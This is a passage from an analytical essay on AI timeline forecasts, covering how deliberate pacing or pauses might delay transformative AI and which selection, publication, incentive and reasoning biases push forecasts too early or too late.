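The same problem came up in 2022, when Cotra published an update to earlier timelines. Cotra's original report had stated that it did not model events that might halt normal AI research. One reader replied that governments might well intervene, because advanced AI would take decisions away from people. Governments can easily control the few expensive factories that make the chips, the reader argued, and the pandemic had shown how drastically they act when a threat seems big enough. The reader thought all the conditional timelines would look bad in hindsight if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, but accepted that a conditional forecast misleads nobody if the forecaster states the condition at the start. Another reader expected regulation to come too late, because people play down each new advance in AI. Neither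 estimated how likely a long delay was.

A vague condition also makes a forecast harder to grade. Suppose companies pause for two months in 2027 and TED-AI still hasn't arrived by 2030. The forecasters could say that their condition wasn't met, but a two-month pause would explain very little of the delay. A fair grader would estimate how much delay the pause caused and judge the forecast on the remaining error.

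### The Swift Centre panel

Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (December 2026) reports estimates that Macroscopic Ventures, a funder of work on AI risks, commissioned from forecasters at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The forecasters estimated the chance that pacing would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months, both for pacing required by the US government and for deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary measures by companies. Their pooled estimate was a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay TED-AI by at least a year.

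The forecasters disagreed most clearly about whether the US government would cause even a one-month delay. Four put the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%. The average, roughly 45%, matches no one's estimate. The lower group tended to expect AI soonest, so they saw less time for the government to act.

A one-month delay from any kind of pacing seemed much easier to reach, and some forecasters thought that companies' existing safety measures might already have caused one. Longer delays would need more companies to take part, and the forecasters thought that this might require government action, which would be more likely after AI caused a catastrophe. State governments are more likely than the federal government to try, but less able to cause a major delay. Federal pacing would need the President's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress.

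The forecasters also disagreed about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and about the chance of a deal between the two countries. This explains much of their disagreement about long delays. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would extend to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplying those estimates by the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay.

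The 19% figure is plausible, because Lifland estimates that even the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would cause only about two months of delay. But the figure comes from a small group of generalists, and nobody has a track record on this kind of question. Oscar advises against deferring to it fully, and suggests that the group may have underestimated the chance that a short pause would give people time to agree on a longer one.

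### Adding a delay to a forecast

Oscar then added the panel's delay to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which made the median date for TED-AI 7 to 9 months later. For each forecaster, Oscar first shifted the August model's spread of TED-AI dates to match the November median and chance of arrival by the end of 2027. Oscar drew the delay at random from the panel's pooled forecast, filling in the values between the four thresholds.

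This result looks odd at first, because the median delay was only about 4 months. The mean delay was about 8 months, because a few of the possible delays are very long. If *T* is the date without a slowdown and *D* is the delay, then for any date *x*

P(*T* + *D* ≤ *x*) = the average, over all possible delays, of P(*T* ≤ *x* − *D*)

When *T* is about equally likely to fall in any month near its median, each month of delay reduces the chance of arrival by date *x* equally. A 4-month delay then has the same effect as an even chance of an 8-month delay or none, so the median date moves by the mean delay.

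For example, suppose that without a slowdown TED-AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 60 months, so the median is month 30. Suppose also that the delay is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4, 10 or 24 months. The median delay is then 4 months and the mean is 8.

| Delay | Chance of TED-AI by month 34 | Chance of TED-AI by month 38 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 63% |
| 2 months | 53% | 60% |
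| 4 months | 50% | 57% |
| 10 months | 40% | 47% |
| 24 months | 17% | 23% |
| Average | 43% | 50% |

Pacing moves the median arrival of TED-AI by 8 months, from month 30 to month 38. A 24-month delay cuts the chance of arrival by month 34 to 17%, while no delay raises it only to 57%, so the average across the possible delays is still below 50% in month 34. The mean delay matters only because the arrival date is so uncertain. If everyone knew that TED-AI would otherwise arrive in exactly month 30, the new median would be month 34.

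The panel's longest threshold was two years, so its answers do not distinguish a two-year delay from a permanent halt. This distinction affects the mean much more than the median. If the 24-month delay in the example became a permanent halt, the mean delay would be infinite, but the median date would move only from month 38 to between months 41 and 42.

Oscar's sum may also count some pacing twice. Oscar reads the November forecast as assuming no more pacing than in the recent past. If the panel's delays include a month that existing measures have already caused, both figures may include that month. A one-month error would not change the result much.

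### Whether fast timelines make pacing more likely

Oscar's calculation makes the convenient but probably wrong assumption that pacing is equally likely however soon TED-AI would otherwise arrive. Governments will have more time to understand AI and pass laws if it takes longer, but faster progress will make events more alarming and the need for pacing more obvious.

The next table uses the same invented example but varies how the delay depends on the timeline. Without a slowdown, TED-AI would have arrived in the first 30 months in the "early" cases and in the next 30 months in the "late" cases. The mean delay is 8 months in every row except the first.

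| Delay | TED-AI within 12 months | TED-AI within 24 months | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20% | 40% | Month 30 |
| Same on every timeline | 11% | 27% | Month 38 |
| Half as long if early, 1.5 times as long if late | 13% | 33% | Month 35 |
| 1.5 times as long if early, half as long if late | 9% | 24% | Month 40 |

Pacing delays the median arrival by 5 months rather than 8 if governments mainly need time before they act, and by 10 months if they mainly need alarm. In the extreme case where pacing never affects early timelines, the median stays at month 30 however much pacing delays the later ones, because half of the possible arrivals happen before anyone acts.

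Oscar expects the need for time to matter more. The panel's answers offer some support, since the forecasters with the shortest timelines tended to think government pacing less likely, but they may also differ from the others in other ways, such as how much they trust Congress. The pattern also suggests a mismatch in Oscar's calculation, which adds a delay pooled from people with short and long timelines to the AI Futures Project's very short forecasts. The answers from the forecasters with the shortest timelines may fit those forecasts better, and they would give a smaller shift.

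A long deliberate slowdown would also take time to begin if it has to wait for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, so on the fastest timelines TED-AI would probably arrive before the catastrophe. This estimate is rough, and rapid progress would itself raise the risk of such an event.

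Events in the autumn of 2026 provide evidence that alarm leads people to call for a pause. After METR's report on Anthropic led many people to shorten their timelines, Lifland and colleagues called for one. So did the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. But calls for a pause do not delay AI progress by themselves, and most of these people were already worried about AI.

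The two effects probably apply to different kinds of pacing. Alarm could produce short delays even on fast timelines, because a company can decide within weeks to delay a training run, while a law or treaty takes much longer. On balance, pacing probably moves the median somewhat less than Oscar's 7 to 9 months.

### Other published probabilities of a pause

Most of the other published probabilities that seem to measure the chance of a slowdown are about events that could happen without delaying TED-AI.

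The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Such a restriction might not slow AI research at all, because a company that could not release a model could still use it to build the next one. The question also excludes some strong measures. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Some respondents thought that governments would be slow to restrict releases because companies were already holding models back voluntarily. A low forecast for government action may therefore partly reflect an expectation that companies will slow down voluntarily.

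Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* collected questions about a treaty between the United States and China that "controls or monitors" AI development. A treaty that only required companies to report large training runs could count as monitoring. In 2025 forecasters gave a 16% chance that both countries would be party to a qualifying treaty by 2030, and a 26% chance that they would sign one by then. Some gap makes sense, because a country can sign a treaty without ratifying it, as both did with the 1996 ban on nuclear tests. However, only 22 people answered one question and 26 the other, so part of the gap may be chance. At another point that year, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed a 19% chance by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035.

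A new organisation would be an even weaker constraint. The Metaculus question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* showed a 35% chance that at least three G7 countries would join one.

The strictest wording is in Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which showed 23% by the end of 2033. The agreement must be binding, stop or tightly limit the most advanced training, and include real enforcement. It must also cover all the major powers, or a group of them prepared to act against countries that refuse. Surprisingly, the 23% is about as high as Metaculus' figures for a treaty that might only monitor development. This could be because the Manifold question does not require China's consent if a coalition enforces the ban, but a more likely explanation is that very few people had traded on it, all with play money.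 A moratorium in 2033 would come too late to delay TED-AI on most of the AI Futures Project's timelines.

Forecasts about a single company can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with a lasting slowdown. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) showed a 2.5% chance that one of the three would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. Manifold's copy of that question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, would count a pause of any length. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported that on 10 October 2026, people betting real money gave Anthropic a 40% chance of pausing training within three weeks. The rise from 2.5% reflects how much the politics had changed, but a pause of a few weeks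 by one company would hardly affect when TED-AI arrives.

| Event | Deadline | Probability | Would it have to delay TED-AI? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pacing delays TED-AI by a year or more | None | 19% | Yes | Oscar |
| Binding, enforced international moratorium | End of 2033 | 23% | Only if it came in time | Manifold |
| US and China party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI | 2030 | 16% or 19% | No | Metaculus |
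| US and China sign such a treaty | 2030 | 26% | No | Metaculus |
| New AI safety organisation with three G7 members | Before 2029 | 35% | No | Metaculus |
| US, Britain or EU restricts an AI release | 2030 | 50% | No | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Anthropic pauses training | End of October 2026 | 40% | Hardly | 24/7 Wall St. |

These figures are all compatible with the Swift Centre panel's estimates. Someone could consistently give a 50% chance to a restricted release, 20% to a treaty and much less than 19% to a year's delay. Only the panel estimated how long the delay would be, which a forecaster needs to know to adjust a date.

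### How much the condition explains

If the panel is right, the AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI looks at most 7 to 9 months too early when it is quoted without the no-slowdown condition. That is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were 26 months apart, although both assumed no slowdown. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put machines that outperform people at every task in 2047, about 19 years after the AI Futures Project expects TED-AI. An eight-month correction would close less than 5% of that gap, and it might close even less because the respondents were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

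Deliberate slowdowns can't explain the errors in earlier forecasts, since almost nobody had deliberately slowed AI development by then. Most of the large errors on test scores were also underestimates of progress, whereas a slowdown would have led to overestimates.

The assumption of no deliberate slowdown matters more for plans that cover only the next two years. As an illustration, Oscar suggests that allowing for pacing might raise the chance of reaching the end of 2028 without TED-AI from about 20% to about 40%. That would make safety work that takes a few years to produce results perhaps twice as valuable. Readers who missed this assumption would be too quick to abandon such work.

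The correction would also be much larger for anyone who expects a lasting halt. Suppose there is a 44% chance of a permanent halt before the Automated Coder arrives, regardless of when it would otherwise arrive. The overall chance of arrival then reaches 50% only at the date by which the no-slowdown forecast puts it at 90%. This would move Kokotajlo's median in the August forecasts from Lifland and colleagues from November 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from January 2030 to October 2070.

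## Pressures toward forecasts that are too fast

Dropping the no-slowdown condition makes a forecast sound faster than it is. Critics have also proposed reasons why the forecasts themselves might be too fast. Some concern whose forecasts the public hears. If people who expect AI soon are more likely to become experts, publish predictions or attract readers, those forecasts will be too fast on average, even if every forecaster reasons well. Other reasons concern flaws in the reasoning itself, regardless of who makes the forecast. Readers can correct for an unrepresentative set of forecasters without knowing anything about AI, but they have to examine an argument to find its flaws.

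### Who becomes an expert

People who are optimistic about AI seem more likely to choose a career in it, which could bias expert forecasts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains that a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and views about the history of technology. If optimists enter the field more often, experts will expect human-level AI sooner than equally well-informed people picked at random would. The effect should be stronger among researchers who work on general AI, because that subfield most attracts people who think human-level AI is feasible soon.

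AI Impacts compared these groups in a collection of public predictions gathered by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. The median researcher on general AI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI researchers expected it several decades sooner than people from other fields, though that comparison used small and ambiguous samples. Most of the published predictions came from the more optimistic groups, with researchers on general AI making 13 of 41 statements since 2000 and other AI researchers making 16.

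AI Impacts treats the gaps as roughly the largest that the bias could be. It also argues that most of the bias would be in the smaller, selected group, which simple arithmetic confirms. Suppose that a group makes up a share *s* of a population that is right on average, and that it differs from everyone else by *G* years purely because of optimism. Its forecasts are then too early by

(1 − *s*) × *G*

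and everyone else's are too late by *s* × *G*. If researchers on general AI were a tenth of the field and the gap was 20 years, their forecasts would be 18 years too early and their colleagues' two years too late.

The gaps might instead reflect differences in knowledge. Researchers on general AI may have expected it sooner because they understood it better, in which case correcting for their optimism would make the forecasts worse. The collection doesn't show which explanation is right. The gap between experts and outsiders may not even have been real, since Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts made similar predictions in an earlier version of the same collection.

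More recent evidence favours knowledge over selection as the explanation for experts' optimism, at least on near-term questions. The experts beat the superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, so correcting their forecasts for optimism would have made them less accurate. Selection may still affect forecasts of distant dates, where there is less feedback. But a two-decade correction comes from a time when most people thought human-level AI was decades away, and it makes little sense for a forecast of 2028. If the bias is proportional to the length of the forecast, it is now more likely to be years than decades.

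### Which predictions become public

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that published predictions skew early because people who expect AI in ten years have more reason to write about it than those who expect it in a hundred, and because publishers prefer alarming books. People also like to say things they think others don't believe, but on its own this would favour very late predictions as well as very early ones.

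The way people collect predictions can add to the bias toward early dates. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. MIRI's collection includes Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't give a date when a computer will pass.

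Careful record-keeping fixes that case, but a subtler version is harder to avoid. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. If the ten dates are 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095, their median is 2050, but the median of the five published dates is 2025, even though nobody has made a mistake or tried to alarm anyone.

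To estimate the actual size of the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which ask everyone the same question and take little effort to answer. At a very rough estimate, the surveys' median dates were less than a decade later. This difference doesn't include the effect of optimists being more likely to enter the field, because most of the surveys also went to AI researchers.

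Publication effects can't explain the forecasts of a fixed panel such as LEAP, because its members answer whatever they are asked. Those forecasts were too slow on most measures of AI's abilities. Publication effects matter much more for the predicted dates that dominate public debate, which mostly come from people who chose to publish them.

### Money and status

Forecasters may also gain from predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in the LessWrong post *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that social and economic pressures systematically shorten timelines and that people were "being duped into believing a lie". She cited a 2019 survey in which 73% of technology executives expected artificial general intelligence within ten years.

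Taylor described three pressures. One is that projects raise more money when they promise quick results. In 2009, for example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later backed a project under his leadership with a planned cost of more than €1 billion, but it did not produce a simulated brain. Another pressure is that governments pay for AI when they fear that a rival will get it first. Taylor's example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and spent about $400 million without reaching its main goals.

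The remaining pressure was on critics. When Gary Marcus pointed out in 2018 that deep learning could not reason, several researchers replied that everyone already knew this or that he should propose an alternative. Taylor argued that if only people with their own plan for building AI may criticise the current one, the public will always hear that some plan is about to work.

The last example is the weakest. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers Taylor quoted, replied that the quotation lacked context and that he was more sceptical than Marcus about AI arriving soon. Yann LeCun, another of Marcus's critics, had said publicly that truly intelligent machines were very far away. Neither was attacking Marcus to protect a belief in short timelines, though Taylor's point was about the effect of such replies, not the intention behind them.

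**The most important objection was that someone could write an equally good essay alleging the opposite bias.** Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that Taylor had listed only the pressures on one side. In terms of probability, an essay about motives changes the odds that forecasts are biased towards early dates by the factor

P(essay | bias) / P(essay | no bias)

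If a skilled writer could write an equally convincing essay whether or not its claim was true, the essay has a Bayes factor of 1 and should change nobody's mind. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. The results could differ depending on which bias was stronger.

Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally compelling essay about the opposite bias without lying. She added that courts still hear cases even though lawyers can argue for anything, because some cases turn out stronger than others. That is a fair defence of making a one-sided case, but a court also hears the other side before it decides. Another reader supplied part of the other side, arguing that researchers can attract most of the same money by saying that human-level AI is far away but that today's narrower systems will be hugely useful, without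 having to think about the dangers of human-level AI. Taylor showed that pressures towards early dates exist, but not that they outweigh the pressures towards late ones.

Alexander also noted that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits. Another reader thought this made the problem worse, because a technology with great promise and great dangers is ideal advertising for think tanks and universities that sell advice about it. Safety groups have a similar interest, since donors and recruits respond to urgency.

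Some testimony suggests that this interest affects behaviour. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), quotes a co-founder who had left the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. The co-founder said that one usually hidden aim was to make participants scared of AI and perhaps recruit them to work on it. This is one person's account of one organisation, and it concerns how dangerous AI is more than when it will arrive.

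Some safety groups have little to gain from predicting early dates. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that the case for an indefinite pause holds for a wide range of timelines. She thinks people discuss dates so much because it "feels like a game" and they want to have the right answer. A group that predicts early dates also risks losing credibility if those dates pass without the predicted progress.

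The size of these effects is hard to estimate. Todd's review suggests that company leaders' short-range predictions were up to a year early. Some of that error may come from ordinary overconfidence about their own projects, which they would have even without investors. A fair estimate for funders and safety groups would require comparing their forecasts with those of equally informed people who had nothing to gain, and the critics don't make that comparison.

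### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Someone's motives affect how much a reader should learn from their unsupported opinion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2030, then hears a forecaster say it will happen. The table gives invented figures for how often two forecasters would say this.

| Forecaster | Says so if it is true | Says so if it is false | Reader's new estimate |
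|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Company head raising money | 95% | 90% | 31% |

The company head would say much the same thing in either case, so the statement is almost no evidence. But it doesn't lower the estimate below 30%, and it would be a mistake to conclude that AI must be far off because its promoters are biased.

A company head's motive does not by itself weaken an argument that readers can check. The growth in time horizons that METR measured is equally strong evidence whoever cites it. The motive is a good reason to look for evidence the company head left out, such as tests on which AI did badly, but only finding such evidence would weaken the argument.

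Reboot's *The future is constructed, not predicted*, a conversation about *AI 2027*, concludes that forecasters' intentions matter because forecasts are hard to evaluate. This is true of the parts of a forecast that rest on judgement, but much less true of published data and code, which outsiders can inspect.

Events since 2019 also show that forecasters' motives are weak evidence about whether their forecasts are wrong. One reader who had shared some of Taylor's doubts wrote six years later that AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated it. The executives' ten-year deadline runs until 2029, so nobody can judge their forecast yet, but by late 2026 it no longer looked absurd.

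### Arguments that people search for harder

Even if no one gains from a conclusion, the arguments for it may be better developed because its supporters worked harder on them. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thinks this has happened with AI risk, because a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI will be powerful and dangerous, and no community had spent as much effort looking for arguments against. He was criticizing very high estimates of the risk, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, but the same imbalance would affect arguments about when powerful AI will arrive.

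He quotes a colleague's comparison with Christian apologists. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on rebutting it, so a fair-minded outsider may find that the defenders have an answer to everything. Similarly, a neuroscientist or engineer who finds the case for AI risk implausible usually works on something else. If asked, they would give a quick objection that the community already has a reply to, though years of work might have made the objection much stronger.

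Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side, but people have found 80% of those on one side and 20% of those on the other. A reader will see 16 arguments against four, although the true balance is even. The reader could weigh every published argument perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

This criticism is about which arguments have been published, so it doesn't identify a flaw in any of them. The colleague conceded that the same pattern occurs when the better-organised side is right. For example, biologists are right about evolution and have built up a large stock of replies to creationists.

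The imbalance has also shrunk since 2023. Marcus, LeCun, Chollet, Naam, and Kapoor and colleagues have all developed detailed cases against rapid progress or its importance, often as part of their work. Some of their claims have held up poorly against later results, and lack of effort is a less likely explanation for that. Sempere himself did not think that very advanced AI was particularly likely to arrive soon, and gave a 40% chance that systems able to plan and seek power would be feasible and affordable by 2070. That looks low after the progress of the next four years, so his forecast was probably too slow even though he was alert to selection effects.

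Sempere noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and he suspected that local leaders treated belief in short timelines as a sign of being rational. Some of the change could come from better information, since people who move there meet AI researchers and see new systems early. But he argues that people separated from their usual surroundings are easier to persuade of almost anything, true or false. Agreement among people who live and work together should therefore count for less than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

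### Why alarming dates travel further

Readers spread some forecasts much more than others. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, compared talk about AI risk on LessWrong to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising but actually repeats. He suggested that the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, and that some members might be expressing old emotional pain as fear about the world. He wanted members to stop and reconsider if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it had in mid-2025.

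The psychological theory is speculation, as Valentine partly acknowledged. He offered no evidence that people with short timelines are in more emotional pain than others, and even if they are, their arguments might be sound. His comparison does imply a test, though he called it slow and noisy. If distress drives the forecasts, the expected dates should keep moving later. Kokotajlo's dates did slip by about a year before mid-2025, but they moved earlier again in 2026. AI has also kept improving since Valentine's post, as the growth in time horizons shows.

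The comments on the post were more useful than the theory. One commenter objected that 2028 was a poor date for a check, because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Valentine was surprised, since almost everything he heard was about the next few years. Another commenter explained that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had their own websites and far more publicity than other forecasts. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* site within a few weeks. An outsider could easily take these two for the typical view.

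The next table illustrates the effect with five invented, equally credible forecasters. In this example, a forecast gets attention in inverse proportion to how far away its predicted date is.

| Forecast | Share of forecasters | Share of what the public hears |
|---|---|---|
| AI in 2 years | 20% | 57% |
| AI in 5 years | 20% | 23% |
| AI in 10 years | 20% | 11% |
| AI in 20 years | 20% | 6% |
| AI in 40 years | 20% | 3% |

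Suppose the median forecaster expects AI in ten years, but more than half of the forecasts the public hears are for two. No one knows how much a forecast's date actually affects the attention it gets, so this example shows only that the public can get a badly distorted picture even when forecasters are honest.

Readers can also mistake a careful warning for a confident prediction. Someone might publish a scenario with early dates because a 10% chance of drastic change within two years deserves far more attention than it gets. Valentine replied that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either no chance or a certainty.

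Some commenters suspected that the scenario's authors had picked an early year to frighten people. Kokotajlo answered that he had believed the timeline was that short. One of the authors later said they kept 2027 because it had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and moving a nearly finished story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. Attention can still favor fast forecasts even if nobody exaggerates.

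### Mistaking importance for probability

One commenter in that debate defended the heavy coverage of short timelines because people need to act now if AI will arrive very soon, while much of the work can wait if it will take 20 years. Planners have other reasons to give short timelines extra weight. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each additional person's contribution is likely to matter more. It is also easier to see what would help in a world that still resembles the present.

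All of this is a good reason to prepare for early dates, but none of it makes them more likely. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of short timelines, and that work aimed at them is worth three times as much if they occur as work aimed at long timelines is if those occur. Their share of the total expected value is

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

An organisation might sensibly spend 43% of its budget on short timelines, but its staff would be wrong to start saying that the chance of short timelines is 43%. If they then use that figure to plan the next budget and apply the factor of three again, the share rises to 69%, although nothing about AI has changed.

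This is a reasoning error, so it could affect a careful forecaster with no audience. It is unclear how often people make it. In the discussion of Taylor's post, one commenter suggested that timelines that looked distorted might come from a reasonable habit of planning for urgent cases, and another replied that people should settle the probabilities before weighing how much each outcome matters. In Valentine's thread, a commenter similarly argued that alarming forecasts spread for reasons unrelated to strategy, so readers should correct for that before deciding how much extra attention short timelines deserve.

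### Treating a detailed scenario as a likely one

Adding specific events to a forecast can't make it more probable, because each one is another thing that has to happen. Yet a detailed story is easier to imagine than a bare claim, and people often find it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this mistake in professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability on average, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

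Suppose that a scenario has five steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening on schedule if the earlier ones did. The chance that all five happen on schedule is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Even when each step in a scenario is likely, the whole sequence will probably take longer than the sum of its steps, because something unexpected usually goes wrong. One commenter in a discussion of *AI 2027* gave the example of a project whose steps add up to four months but whose best estimate is six. A scenario in which every step goes smoothly will tend to give a date earlier than its authors' own median, as *AI 2027* did. The authors acknowledged this, so the error is mainly that of readers who took the scenario for the forecast.

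**An outcome can be likely even if each story that leads to it is unlikely.** AI might reach the same level by several routes. If three independent routes each had a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 70%. In practice the routes would share obstacles, such as a shortage of chips, so the figure would be lower.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also produce the opposite error, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. If each of five steps has a true chance of 95%, the chance of all five is 77%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% will get 33%. Nate Soares of MIRI made this objection to a well-known step-by-step estimate of AI risk. Sempere felt social pressure to accept the objection and dismiss the low estimate. He preferred to allow both that the method may be biased downwards and that the outcome may depend on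 several separate things going a certain way.

He also separates the probability that a model gives from the probability that a forecaster should believe, which has to allow for the model being wrong. If a model gives an 80% chance of some ability by 2030, but there is a 40% chance that the model is badly wrong and the answer is then only 20%, the overall chance is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%

He had the impression that the people most convinced of AI risk tended to skip this step. He expected unexpected events, such as wars and pandemics that disrupt the chip supply, to mostly cause delays. That is plausible for disasters, but the unexpected technical developments since then have mostly sped up progress.

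### Choices inside the *AI 2027* model

The most detailed criticism of a fast forecast came in June 2025, when titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the code and documents behind the scenario's date for superhuman coders. These are AI systems that can do a researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. The criticism did not rely on any theory about anyone's motives.

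The model gave about 40% of its weight to an accelerating curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With the model's initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon on that curve becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting length. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for superhuman coders moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. That date therefore depended much more on the shape of the curve than on the starting horizon, and titotal found little justification for the shape. The original model also included no uncertainty about the 10% figure.

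As one argument for the accelerating curve, the forecasters noted that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But this shorter delay counts against the accelerating curve, because it makes recent progress look faster on a graph of release dates than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards in time, it implied that research had already sped up since 2022 by much more than the 3–30% one of the forecasters had estimated.

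The forecasters preferred a second method, which began with the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench. Their documents showed a curve fitted to past scores, which put that date between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation used ranges the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the curve. One range was August 2025 to November 2026, earlier than the curve, and the other was September 2025 to January 2031, with a later median. Lifland said the curve had informed these ranges.

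To show how much freedom a modeller has, titotal drew six curves, each of which a modeller could say fits the data if they had a reason to ignore some of the points. Across the six curves, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders ranges from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes and promised corrections. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility, and that their model was the least bad one available. When other readers asked which model titotal would use instead, titotal declined to offer one and recommended plans that would work under a very wide range of dates. A critic can show that a model is unsound without offering a better one, but people who have to make plans still need some estimate, and rejecting this model doesn't establish that AI will arrive later than it predicts.

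Despite the model's flaws, not all of its forecasts were too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded them and found that the 80% time horizon grew in 2025 at almost exactly the pace of a central run of the model. This is one measure over less than a year, and the match could be luck, but it shows that a badly supported argument can still lead to a fairly accurate forecast.

The critique also shows where the pressures on forecasters could affect a forecast that looks like a calculation. AI Impacts expects selection for optimism to matter only where predictions rest on personal judgement rather than on a procedure others can check. In this model, the modellers used their judgement to set the shape of the curve, how fast the doublings shortened and when AI would match the best experts on RE-Bench, so an optimist and a sceptic could have reached dates years apart with the same data and code.

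## Pressures toward forecasts that are too slow, and tests for both directions

Wrongly predicting drastic change can make a forecaster look like a crank. Predicting little change is safer, because even if it's wrong, many others have usually made the same mistake. This pushes public forecasts towards late dates, just as the need for money and attention pushes them towards early ones. When Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, many critics said it repeated company leaders' hype. Todd now judges that about half of the article's figures for the end of 2026 were on track and the rest too slow.

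Suppose that wrongly predicting rapid progress damages a forecaster's reputation three times as much as wrongly predicting slow progress. It then pays to predict rapid progress only if its probability is above

3/(3 + 1) = 75%

Fear of embarrassment could keep everyone in a field from publicly predicting rapid progress, even if they all privately put the chance of it at 60%. Asking for probabilities and paying for accuracy removes much of this pressure. Hypermind did both, and its forecasters still predicted far slower progress than occurred, so fear of embarrassment can't be the whole explanation.

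A habit of predicting no change may also make forecasts too slow. The habit works well in tournaments about politics, because most of the dramatic events that organisers ask about don't happen by the deadline. But "no change" is ambiguous when a quantity is already growing. If a time horizon has just risen from 1.5 to 3 hours in four months, "no change" could mean that in a year it will still be 3 hours, that it will reach 7.5 hours by adding 1.5 hours every four months, or that it will reach 24 hours by doubling every four months.

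Correcting for other people's optimism can also make a forecast too slow. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists past forecasts by members of the AI Futures Project. In 2021, Lifland's median for human-level AI was 2060, and he generally assumed that people drawn to AI and AI safety leaned towards short timelines. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU tests, and to 2031 by April 2025.

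### Underestimating exponential growth

The best-tested pressure toward forecasts that are too slow is people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

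*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes the error with a simple model. If the true series grows by a factor of e^*b* at each step, people continue it at roughly

e^(β*b*)

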